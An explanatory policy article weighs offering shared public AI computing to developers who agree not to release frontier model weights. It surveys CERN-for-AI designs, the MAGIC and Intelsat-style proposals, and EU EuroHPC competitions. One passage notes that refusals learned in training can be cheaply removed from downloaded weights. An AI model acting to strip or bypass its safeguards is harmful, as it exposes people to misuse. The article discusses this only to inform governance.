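# Offering access to shared international AI computing in return for not releasing model weights

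## What is the bargain, and why would anyone propose it?

Conditional access to shared computing is a proposal to limit the publication of highly capable AI models. A group of states, or a public body acting for them, would run a large computing facility and open it to AI developers who agree not to release their most capable models for anyone to download. Developers would get processing power that they would otherwise have to buy or do without, in return for a restraint that the funders may be unable or unwilling to impose by law. The idea draws on proposals for a "CERN for AI", a loose name, after the physics laboratory near Geneva, for pooling states' money and talent in one AI research organisation, and on a separate literature about sharing the benefits of AI between countries. No facility is known to operate on such terms.

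A recent release shows what the exchange would involve. On 6 October 2026 the French company Mistral opened a preview of its largest language model, Mistral Large 4, through its own interface, so people could use the model but nobody outside the company could copy it. Mistral promised to publish the weights by the end of the month and did so on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three weeks of extra training between the preview and the release raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence.

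Suppose that on 20 October a publicly funded computing cluster had offered Mistral a large block of processing time for its next models. In return, Mistral would keep serving Large 4, and any later model at least as capable, through its own interface and not release their weights. No one made this offer, but under it Mistral could still have trained, improved and sold its models, giving up only the public download.

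### Weights, training and the download that nobody can take back

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes them as the parameters that define how a model behaves. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion weights. To train a model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Training takes a great deal of compute, the processing capacity that AI models need to learn and to run. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites an estimate of $78 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

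Running a finished model costs far less than training it. The examples in Large 4's documentation all use eight graphics processors, according to news.at, which is beyond a home computer but within reach of a modest company or a university department. So whoever downloads the weights gets a trained model without paying for the training.

Open release means publishing the weights so that anyone can download them, whatever the licence says. Large 4's licence permits further training and commercial use, but anyone who wants to offer the model to others as a service needs a separate agreement. Such terms bind only people who respect them or whom a court can reach. Özcan and colleagues point to Meta's open models, which Chinese military users allegedly adapted even though the licence forbade it.

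Open models come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. A company that serves a model through its own interface can block a user, fix a fault or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to copies that others hold, and deleting the original page does not remove those copies.

The same holds for the safeguards inside the model. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models. But the model learned these refusals in training, and someone who holds the weights can remove them with further training at little cost. Users can also weaken them by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often miss the change. The 96.6 per cent figure therefore applies to the model as Mistral published it, and may not apply to versions that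 others have modified.

### Restraint and openness

Those who want restraint start from this irreversibility. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it after finding it harmless, but has no remedy if it publishes a model and later finds it dangerous. Özcan and colleagues claim there is broad agreement that future models will probably give motivated people of average expertise real help with work ranging from making new pathogens to automating cyberattacks. They add that without testing beforehand, society may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. They concede that, as of July 2025, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open model. According to news.at, Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier. It published the model with what it calls adjusted safeguards.

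The argument from irreversibility is a good one, but it leaves out what would-be users of the model lose by waiting. Mistral says that open weights let developers, companies and institutions "own, customize, and control their AI". That control has practical value for an organisation that may not send its data to an outside provider. The contractor Booz Allen, one of the firms that tested Large 4, cites clients with strict rules on where data may reside. Openness also lets more people build things. Özcan and colleagues cite a count of nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That was almost double the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The economic benefit of open models in particular is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues draw their monetary estimates from studies of open science and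 open-source software, and they acknowledge that direct evidence is limited.

Few people hold either position without qualification. Özcan and colleagues, for example, want release to depend on whether each model has been shown to be safe. That view is compatible with a release condition, a rule that grants access to a facility only to parties that do not openly release models above a stated threshold. Such a rule would not affect the great majority of open models, and whether it is too strict depends largely on where the threshold is set.

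### Protection at the level of the least restrained

A government generally cannot keep a dangerous capability out of circulation by negotiating with one developer. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. The public can always download the best model that anyone has chosen to release, so protection depends on the least restrained developer able to build such a model.

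Mistral's own charts suggest that an attacker looking for help would not have been much worse off if Mistral had accepted the imaginary offer of 20 October. On a test of finding, reproducing and repairing software vulnerabilities, they show Large 4 scoring 51 per cent, below two other open models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57. On refusing malicious cyber requests, they show Large 4 scoring 97 per cent and another open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scoring 51. A company's launch material is weak evidence of how readily its rivals' models refuse, but Mistral had no reason to overstate the two vulnerability scores that beat its own.

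Partial participation can still be useful. If ten developers can train a model above some threshold, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of publishing its weights, the chance that at least one does so is about 65 per cent. If eight of them accept a release condition and keep to it, the chance falls to 19 per cent. But if one of the two left outside is certain to publish, restraint by the other nine can at most delay publication.

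The date of a release can matter because a delay of some months gives defenders time to repair software or prepare in other ways. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Developers still have capabilities to withhold, since human graders in Mistral's October 2026 comparison preferred the code of Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, to that of Large 4 in 78 per cent of cases.

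Each developer that stops publishing model weights leaves more of the demand for open models to those that continue. If only one company, institute or state able to train a highly capable model and publish its weights remained outside the arrangement, it would have that market to itself. The offer needed to bring it in may well be larger than the one that brought in the first participant.

### Why computing and not something else

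Economists call a good excludable if its supplier can keep it from people who do not meet the terms. A published model is not excludable. Neither is the safety that comes from leaving dangerous models unpublished, because a developer that publishes still benefits from everybody else's caution. Common standards usually face this problem. Dennis and colleagues make the same point about states, which may all gain in aggregate while each has a reason to ignore the rules. Access to shared computing is excludable, so the bargain tries to get around the problem by offering it only to those who do not release their model weights.

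Access to a computing facility suits this bargain better than most rewards. Developers that train large models need compute, and Dennis and colleagues note that a cloud provider, whose users reach its machines over a network, can grant, adjust or withdraw access. Money is more flexible for the recipient, but the donor has no further leverage once a grant is spent. The donor also loses leverage if it ships chips to the recipient's own building, so the facility has to keep the machines and sell or lend time on them.

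Even then, the threat of exclusion is weaker than it looks, because closing a developer's account does not recall published weights or recover the computing time already used. A developer could train a model on the shared cluster for a year, publish its weights, and leave with both the model and the reputation. Only the prospect of future access deters a breach, so the temptation to publish is greatest near the end of an access contract, unless the developer expects a renewal.

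A more uncomfortable objection is that the facility would reward potential releasers with the computing they need to build more capable models. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI resources can add competitors at the frontier, and that stronger competition may press developers to cut safety testing short. They also cite modelling work in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, drawing the follower into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Developers who keep the promise would still build more capable models behind closed interfaces, and one who breaks it would put a subsidised model on the internet. A similar objection seems to apply to many subsidies, but here the damage from a single failure is permanent.

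The provider's power to exclude also puts the developer at risk. Providers can break their commitments, and Dennis and colleagues worry that recipients who depend on a shared resource will then be worse off than before, or will accept policies they dislike to keep it. They mention restrictions on developing competing models as one of the terms that could undermine a recipient's independence. A condition against releasing weights is milder because it restricts publication but not development, but that may not reassure a government that wants its own AI industry.

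### The nearest published proposals

Several writers have proposed offering access to AI in exchange for caution. The fullest version is *Chips for Peace* (2024) by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer and former OpenAI employee. O'Keefe borrows from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech and proposes that states make three commitments: to regulate advanced AI at home against catastrophic risks, to share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and to keep non-members from undercutting the arrangement. The benefits could include subsidised use of advanced models, dedicated capacity for running them, help building local expertise, and cash. States that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to advanced AI hardware and software.

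O'Keefe makes a state's place in the whole supply of chips and models conditional on compliance with common safety standards. He never mentions open release, though some of his measures come close to addressing it. He wants clear rules on whether and how developers may deploy a model with dangerous capabilities, security against the theft of weights, and possibly export controls on the weights of high-risk models. A state could hardly control the export of weights while letting a company post them online, so a ban on publishing the most dangerous models seems to follow from his scheme, though he doesn't say so. He does worry that departing states might keep compute and model weights, and writes that benefit-sharing must be "robust to their defection".

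Dennis and colleagues come closer to proposing a shared facility. They suggest that states could make access to AI benefits conditional on taking part in international cooperation, including measures to reduce risk. They also describe a common pool of compute, modelled on CERN, that would admit users according to agreed criteria. The criteria they mention are users' location and whether they intend to benefit poorer countries. To limit misuse, they propose audits, reporting duties and checks by the cloud provider that nobody is training a high-risk model on the shared machines. These safeguards govern what users do inside the facility but don't restrict what they publish afterwards.

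Elsewhere, the same report recommends that developers of the most advanced systems offer controlled access instead of open release, at least at first. The report therefore contains both halves of the bargain but does not connect them. It also lists support for open models as a way to share AI's benefits, because free models lower costs for developers in poorer countries, and it cites India's plans to build its own applications on them. For models above the threshold, the bargain would rule out a way of sharing benefits that the report recommends.

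Other works discuss the incentive more generally. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could serve as a legitimate channel for international access to powerful systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to attract treaty signatories by offering a joint research initiative or a share of AI resources. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that many international benefit-sharing agreements amount to a deal, such as the Nagoya Protocol, which can be crudely read as payment for genetic resources. That protocol rewards countries for letting others use a resource they hold, whereas this bargain would reward a developer for not releasing its model weights.

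### What would have to be true

The release condition is thus an extension of these proposals and needs its own justification. It would work only if five things were true.

1. A shared facility exists, with enough capacity to offer some of it to potential releasers.
2. The rules of the facility can lawfully and politically carry the condition.
3. Someone can check whether members keep the promise.
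4. Access is worth more to a developer than open release.
5. Enough potential releasers accept.

The list is in this order because if an early item fails, the later ones have nothing to apply to. Rules may be a harder obstacle than machinery, because EU public programmes currently reward openness. Checking compliance is easy when a member openly publishes a model, but harder when the weights appear anonymously and the member blames a thief, or when there is no agreement on whether the model was above the threshold.

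Whether the bargain is worth accepting depends partly on the financial value of the access, which must include only computing that the developer could not have bought elsewhere on similar terms. It also depends on what the developer aims to do. Mistral presents open release as its purpose, and says it is committed to building the most capable models in the world and "releasing them openly". A company that sells itself on that promise would have to change its business to accept the condition, and the offer would also have to make up for lost customers.

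## What kinds of shared AI facility have been proposed, and who would run them?

Writers have used the name "CERN for AI" for very different kinds of shared facility, so what a developer could get in exchange for giving up open release depends on which kind is built. Some want a public computing facility where researchers can book time. Others want governments to train models together and license them to the participating countries, or to run the world's only advanced AI laboratory and ban all others.

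*Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), from the American policy institute RAND, starts from this confusion. It reviews CERN's history and groups the competing visions into five concepts. To assess which concept might deliver the most value and what coordination problems stand in its way, it proposes using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that the economist Michael Porter devised to explain why some industries are more profitable than others. The five forces are rivalry among existing firms, the threat of new entrants, the availability of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of buyers. Where these forces are strong, a newcomer keeps little of the value it creates.

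Judged by Porter's framework, an offer of computing in return for restraint looks unpromising. The facility would buy its chips from very few suppliers, above all Nvidia, which could take much of the public money by charging high prices. Its most important customers would be the few developers able to train highly capable models, and they could hold out for better terms, rent from commercial clouds or build their own data centres. All this limits what the facility can demand of its users, and a promise not to publish weights is a large demand. However, the framework leaves out the bargain's main benefit, safety, because nobody pays for it.

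The proposals also differ in purpose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes among facilities that supply computing to any large research project, those devoted to public goods such as clean energy and medicine, and those that study how to understand and control AI systems. When access depends on not releasing model weights, a facility's purpose matters less than what participants receive. They may receive use of finished models, a seat on the board, or time on the chips, which is the easiest of the three for the facility to withdraw.

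Most of the designs have a policy on whether the facility will publish its own models. None of the designs below has a release condition, which would apply to users' own models.

### The laboratory that lent its name

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to do fundamental research on a scale that, according to Chatham House, no single country could afford. Its founding convention, quoted in *Towards the European strategy for particle physics*, limits it to "nuclear research of a pure scientific and fundamental character". *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (2019) explains that member states pay according to their gross domestic product and expect industrial contracts in proportion to what they pay. Each state has one vote on the governing Council regardless of its contribution, and a simple majority settles most questions.

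For most participants, access to CERN means taking part in experiments on its machines. Some 17,500 people from about 1,500 institutes belonged to its experimental collaborations in 2018. This makes CERN a fair model for a shared computing cluster, but a poor one for a condition against releasing model weights, because its convention requires it to publish the results of its work or otherwise make them generally available. The founders wanted a laboratory that did no military work, and open publication reassured everyone that it was doing none.

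An AI facility with CERN's duty to publish its results would arguably have to publish the models it trained, and could hardly forbid its users from publishing theirs. "Results" could be read to mean only scientific findings, which would let the facility publish a paper on how it trained and tested a model while withholding the weights. But other scientists often need the weights to check such a paper, and a laboratory with CERN's traditions would feel pressure to supply them. The drafters of a new charter would do better to write an explicit exception for dangerous models than to rely on this narrower reading.

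CERN's history also suggests how long a treaty organisation can take to set up. In *All sounds good except when you look*, Seifert counts almost four and a half years from the first proposal, in December 1949, to ratification by the twelve founding states. That is longer than the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022.

### Research time on public machines

The least ambitious design is to give researchers time on existing computers. The Swiss foreign ministry launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) in 2024 with the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. ICAIN aims to give researchers, particularly in poorer countries, access to supercomputers and expertise.

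A network of this kind could add a release condition to its user agreements with little legal effort, but the condition would rarely apply, because a university group with a modest allocation is unlikely to train a model anywhere near the threshold. Even if it never affected anyone, the condition would also seem odd in a programme meant to spread AI research more widely.

Much the same applies to a joint institute for research on AI risks. Frazier compares CERN and the UN's climate panel as models for such an institute, and concludes that an international body would do this research better than national or subnational ones. The institute might well have to restrict access to dangerous models, so a rule against publishing weights would suit its work. But its users would be people already worried about risk. The developers whose restraint matters most want to build and sell models, and only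 a facility large enough to help them do so would attract them.

### A European institution that opens its models by default

The most detailed European design is on that scale. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) describe a public institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. They wrote it for the Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind *Beyond the Binary*, after European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for a CERN for AI. They put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres, based on the centre's 2024 report, *CERN for AI*. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the centre estimates that competing with the leading private companies by 2026 would probably take some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips.

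Each member country would have one political representative on a Member Representative Board, possibly with a European Commission representative to break ties. A country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the executive director and set the terms of membership, but would stay out of daily management. Two boards of independent experts would advise it. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the institution was keeping to its purpose, and the Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on expanding programmes and distributing models. Companies could also give advice, but they would not have a vote.

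The founding members would be EU and European Economic Area states and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay more, vote, and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would get cloud products and less sensitive research. The institution could turn away companies with worrying ties to untrusted governments and expel members for serious breaches, such as passing on technology without permission.

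Petropoulos and colleagues call their policy on publishing models flexible, and it has three stages:

1. At first the institution would publish its models openly, so that start-ups could build on them.
2. Once a model posed too grave a risk for open release, the institution would license the weights to qualified firms in return for programme funding.
3. For models that raised extreme security concerns, it would keep the weights and let customers use the models only through its own service.

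The second stage already implies a limited release condition. The licence would have to forbid a firm from posting the model's weights online, and presumably those of modified versions, because doing so would in effect return the model to the first stage. A full release condition would also cover models the firm had trained independently. The institution could defend this extension if it held itself to the same threshold. It would look hypocritical if it published its own model while excluding a company for publishing an equally capable one.

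In this design, participants mostly get access to finished models. The institution would use most of its computing for its own programmes and joint projects with partners, and would rent spare capacity to private companies. Those rentals are the obvious place to attach a release condition, but spare capacity is a weak inducement because a company planning a training run of several months needs to know that the machines will be free. To gain real influence over developers, the institution would have to reserve a share of the cluster for them, which would leave less for the research it exists to do.

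The blueprint recommends making the institution a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that the EU can already set up under its existing treaties (Article 187 TFEU). This would avoid the long wait for a new treaty. A Joint Undertaking can take money from the EU, governments and companies. The EU's shared supercomputing body, EuroHPC, has this form and was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. Countries outside the EU can take part if they have joined the relevant research programmes. However, an institution created under EU law is subject to EU rules on public research and access, whereas a separate treaty could set its own.

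### Middle powers pooling what they have

The Centre for Future Generations bases its argument on Europe's weakness in technology. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and computing but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. It estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. By its count for October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States.

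They propose that these countries share the cost of training, which does not depend on how many people later use the model. They project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to almost $21 billion. They warn that these figures are unreliable, and they cite other forecasts that are much higher. If their projections are roughly right, the €25 billion that the Brussels blueprint sets aside for data centres would buy little more than one leading cluster in 2028.

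The partnership would have a few core facilities, linked to computing in member countries. Members could contribute money, machines, data or staff, and would receive licensing rights in proportion to their contributions. Abecassis and colleagues want governments to oversee the project and appointed managers to run it, but they don't specify a total budget or a voting rule. The main benefit they offer members is guaranteed, cheap access to jointly trained models for their companies, which could then concentrate on adapting them.

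The founding members would decide whether to publish those models, though the memo assumes for illustration that they will license them. A licence could let companies in member countries build on a shared base model that cost billions to train, on condition that they do not publish the result. Those companies would have less reason to pay for base models of their own, and the most capable models in those countries might then all fall under the licence. A company that still trained its own base model would remain free to publish it.

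The politics of keeping weights private are harder. Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership because they distrust dependence on foreign suppliers, who can raise prices, degrade a service or cut it off. They do not think open models solve the problem, partly because they expect security agencies in the leading countries to press for an end to the release of the most advanced ones. A government that joins to escape such decisions may not want a multinational board to decide what its own companies can publish. Abecassis and colleagues also see it as an advantage that members with different interests would find it hard to withhold technology altogether, but the same disagreements make a common rule against releasing weights harder to keep.

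### One laboratory and a ban on the rest

The designs so far leave private developers free to continue training advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to do so. The paper uses a common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Signatory states would require cloud companies to block large training runs, check on one another's enforcement, and stop exporting AI chips to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules.

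The ban would apply to any training run above a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which they expect to lower over time as better methods let developers do more with less computing. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 FLOP a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that over a long run. A cluster of a thousand, which is small by current standards, would therefore reach the limit in about a month.

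The laboratory would be secured like a weapons facility, with no internet connection, background checks for staff, and prison for anyone who disclosed secrets. Its scientists would work on safe designs before powerful ones, and would vet their findings before sharing them, even with researchers in signatory states. The proposal includes no budget or voting rule, and explicitly leaves aside whether such a ban is politically feasible.

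A release condition would be almost redundant here, because nobody outside the laboratory could lawfully train a model above the limit and so have one to release. Member states would receive some influence over how AI develops and a share in the laboratory's output, starting with scientific advances such as new medicines, but not chips. An optional "compute bank" would be the exception, providing processing power remotely and monitoring how people used it. Its users would be working below the limit, where open release remained legal, so a release condition could still have an effect.

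If governments could enforce a worldwide ban on advanced training, they could presumably also ban the release of model weights, and would not need to offer anyone access to computing in return for withholding them.

A voluntary merger of AI companies would be a middle course between such a ban and an offer of computing. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, compares present AI development to a world where people construct buildings alone because the law or mutual distrust keeps them from working together, and where some of the best architects fear that a construction error could kill everyone. He thinks that combining forces would give better and safer results, though he isn't sure it is the right plan overall. Whoever ran the combined project would decide whether to release the member companies' model weights. A company that preferred to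 publish its weights could stay out and face no restriction.

### Shares, votes and good standing

The proposal that comes closest to trading benefits for restraint is modelled on Intelsat, which governments created in 1964 to build and own a global system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than CERN because AGI will mostly serve commercial purposes, not scientific or military ones. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty but warns that the proposal is "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

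The founding members would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for larger training runs than the companies would otherwise attempt. Half the computing would be in the United States. Leaders of all the founding countries would have switches that could shut down the data centres, and each country would keep part of the encrypted weights if the technology allowed.

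Countries would vote in proportion to their ownership, and companies would have no votes. The United States would own 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Releasing a model's weights would count as a major decision and need two-thirds of the vote. According to Forethought's summary, two-thirds of the founding members would also have to agree, but the draft treaty does not include this requirement.

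The omission matters because it could let the United States publish a model by itself. With 52 per cent of the shares, the United States could always block a release, since everyone else together would hold only 48. Whether it could also approve one alone depends on who buys the last 23 per cent. If companies bought all of it, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52 would make up 67.5 per cent of those. That would be enough if the two-thirds rule counted only voting shares. Under the version in the summary, the United States would also need the support of at least five of the other eight founders.

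Under Forethought's proposal, a country outside the project would be in good standing if it had not tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission and had not attacked members, for example with cyberattacks. Countries in good standing could buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. Other non-members would be shut out of AI-related trade. The 10^27 FLOP limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. One of the planned EU gigafactories, with 100,000 chips no faster than an H100, would need more than nine months to reach it.

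These rules restrict training but not publication. A country would remain in good standing even if one of its companies published a model trained just below the limit, however dangerous it was. To include a release condition, the treaty would also have to make good standing depend on whether the country had allowed anyone under its jurisdiction to publish the weights of a model above a given level of capability. The bargain would then be with governments, and each would have to control its own companies by law. The original idea doesn't require this, since a developer could accept an offer of computing even if its government did nothing.

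Full members would get votes, a share of the profits, and the right to buy the most advanced chips. Offering chips is generous when they are scarce, but the project would lose leverage over members once it had delivered them.

### Inspectors first?

Some advocates of binding limits on AI argued in 2026 that a CERN for AI is a distraction. They said a new public laboratory would trail the leading companies by two or three generations of models, and so would do little for safety. They also said a joint research centre would add knowledge, but the shortage is of enforcement and political will. They want governments to agree on red lines that no developer may cross, and then set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

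These critics would make an exception for a joint project that included the leading companies, if governments could combine it with a pause in frontier development. They do not expect this to happen, because the companies are rivals and their leaders are unlikely to give up control. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if all the other big companies were willing, and that he had long dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI drew near. This is somewhat encouraging, but a company risks little by favouring a pause that depends on everyone else's consent.

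The critics are right that a European laboratory would not stop anyone else from publishing weights. The inspections they propose instead may be enough for governments that fear the technology, but would offer little to the reluctant governments that most need persuading. A government that benefits from its companies' open models would be asked to admit inspectors and accept limits, and would get in return only the assurance that others had done the same.

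But an inspectorate can also come with rewards. In a proposal published by the Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit, only countries that sign a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import enough chips to build large amounts of computing. A joint laboratory would train the most advanced models and share them under the inspectorate's supervision. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly combines an inspectorate with an allied public-private partnership to develop frontier AI and a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In plans like these the reward is mostly permission to buy chips, which costs the exporting countries far less than building a cluster and lending it out. That permission is worth less to a country such as China, which makes AI chips of its own.

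Strict inspection also depends on tools that are still being developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several that governments cannot yet rely on, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how much computing a training run used. A rule against open release depends less on these tools than a limit on training does, because a company can hide a training run but not a public download.

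## What do public computing programmes now ask of users about releasing weights?

The European Union already offers computing in return for a promise to publish model weights. In its current competition for developers of large models, one consortium receives a year of time on public supercomputers and must release the finished model openly. Anyone who wanted a European facility to require users not to release their weights would have to persuade the EU to reverse a policy that it put into law and practice in 2026.

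### Free computing time for open models

EuroHPC, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, pools EU and national money to buy supercomputers. EuroHPC JU (2026) lists 12 machines bought so far and 19 "AI factories", which support small firms and start-ups. In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) extended EuroHPC's work to AI gigafactories, much larger facilities that private consortia will run with some public funding.

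Article 12b(11) of the Regulation allows EuroHPC to give free computing time to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models". This time comes from the share of a facility's computing time that the EU receives in exchange for its funding, and member states may add time of their own. EuroHPC must choose the projects through an EU-wide competition, and the resulting models must be "widely available" to public authorities, scientists and businesses in Europe.

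This is a permission, so EuroHPC could comply without holding such a competition. The paragraph also does not define "open". Most people would take an open model to be one whose weights anyone can download, and the current competition requires that. But the paragraph itself requires only that the model be widely available to certain European groups, which a developer could arguably achieve by licensing the model to them or serving it through an interface. That reading is strained, because it makes the word "open" almost redundant. Still, it suggests that the law is less strict than the Commission's programme.

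### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Commission launched the programme, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, on 13 February 2026, less than four weeks after the Regulation entered into force. The single winner would receive up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. According to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the competition should deliver open models for public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe, the groups named in Article 12b(11).

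Cineca, the Italian centre that hosts the EuroHPC supercomputer Leonardo, gives the fullest short statement of the terms in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). The model had to comply with the EU's AI Act and with open science principles, including open weights and architecture. It also needed at least 400 billion parameters, or weights, and a modular design, such as a "mixture of experts", which divides a model into many parts and runs only a few of them for each piece of text. Only companies based in the EU and under EU control could lead a bid, and they needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, lists a commitment to "broad community access to resulting models" among the conditions of entry in its *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, published for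 its members.

Applicants therefore promised to publish a model they had not yet trained, so nobody could know what it would be able to do. The competition also asked for a model that would outperform the state of the art. If the winner succeeds, it will already have committed to releasing one of the most capable models in the world.

The announcements from the Commission, EuroHPC and Cineca mention no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. The AI Act might provide one, since it obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. If withholding the weights were the only adequate way to reduce such a risk, the winner's duty under the Act would conflict with its duty to publish. Cineca's summary lists both duties without ranking them.

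On 19 June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, for a public award of AI computing. The Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) promises an openly available model in all 24 official EU languages. Domyn builds models for banks, governments and heavy industry. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* discusses why the prize did not go to Mistral, and points to Domyn's long practice of installing models on customers' own machines. It also reports that Domyn has a cluster of 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips, separate from the public award. Domyn (2026) describes the award as one of the largest allocations of AI computing the EU has ever made.

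Sharka told Reuters in June that the model would appear within a year. Marchandon reports in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* that Sharka said it would be fully open-source and reproducible, and that companies and governments could run it on their own infrastructure at no cost. He presumably meant that they would pay no licence fee, since they would still need the machines.

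By the end of October the consortium had not released the model. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports, puts its planned size at about 500 billion parameters and its release in 2027, which is consistent with Sharka's schedule. On 20 October Domyn released a much smaller model, Domyn Edge, with 4 billion parameters. Domyn trained it on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of the limit above which the MAGIC proposal would ban private training. Domyn Edge shows that the company can complete a training run on a EuroHPC machine, but it is little evidence of whether the company can build a frontier model.

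Publishing EUROPA's model may add little risk. Anyone can already download Mistral Large 4, which has about twice as many parameters as EUROPA's planned model. Size is a poor guide to capability, as Marchandon also points out, but if EUROPA's model is no better than Large 4 at dangerous tasks, publishing it will give attackers little they could not already get. The promise to publish becomes a serious problem only if the project does as well as the Commission hopes, or if a later competition applies the same rule to a stronger model.

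### An earlier competition that let winners keep their weights

The EU has not always insisted on open weights. In the Large AI Grand Challenge, which took applications from November 2023 to January 2024, small and medium-sized companies competed to train a language model with at least 30 billion parameters. According to the European Commission's *The Large AI Grand Challenge is ongoing*, up to four winners would each receive €250,000 and 2 million hours of graphics-processor time, about a year's use of 230 processors, on Leonardo or LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland.

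The competition received 94 proposals, according to *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* on CORDIS, the EU's portal for research results. The winners were Lingua Custodia, which works on language processing for finance; Textgain, which analyses hate speech; and two translation companies, Unbabel and Tilde. EuroHPC later also gave the fifth-placed company, Multiverse Computing, 800,000 hours on a machine in Barcelona.

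The winners had a year to train their models. According to CORDIS, they would then have to either release the models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. The launch announcement, as reproduced by IEU Monitoring, says only that winners "are expected to" do one or the other, so the obligation may have been weaker at first. Under either wording, a company could train a model on public machines, publish its findings and keep the weights private.

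A facility with a release condition could use almost the same clause, keeping both options for ordinary models but removing the first for models above the threshold. The precedent is modest, because governments are unlikely to worry about a 30-billion-parameter translation model. But it shows that EU funders were recently willing to provide free computing in return for knowledge.

The 2023 call also required projects to have exclusively civil applications, so there is a precedent for limiting how people use publicly funded models. Such a limit is hard to reconcile with open release, because a developer that keeps its own project civil still cannot stop an army from downloading the weights once they are published, as the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models suggests.

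The EU did not explain in any of the announcements why it dropped the option of publishing findings in 2026. The most likely reason is that its aims had changed. It ran the first competition to foster large models in Europe and make the field more visible, but it wanted the second to produce a European model that others could build on, which a research paper would not provide.

| EU programme | What the developer receives | What it owes in return | Can it keep the weights private? |
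|---|---|---|---|
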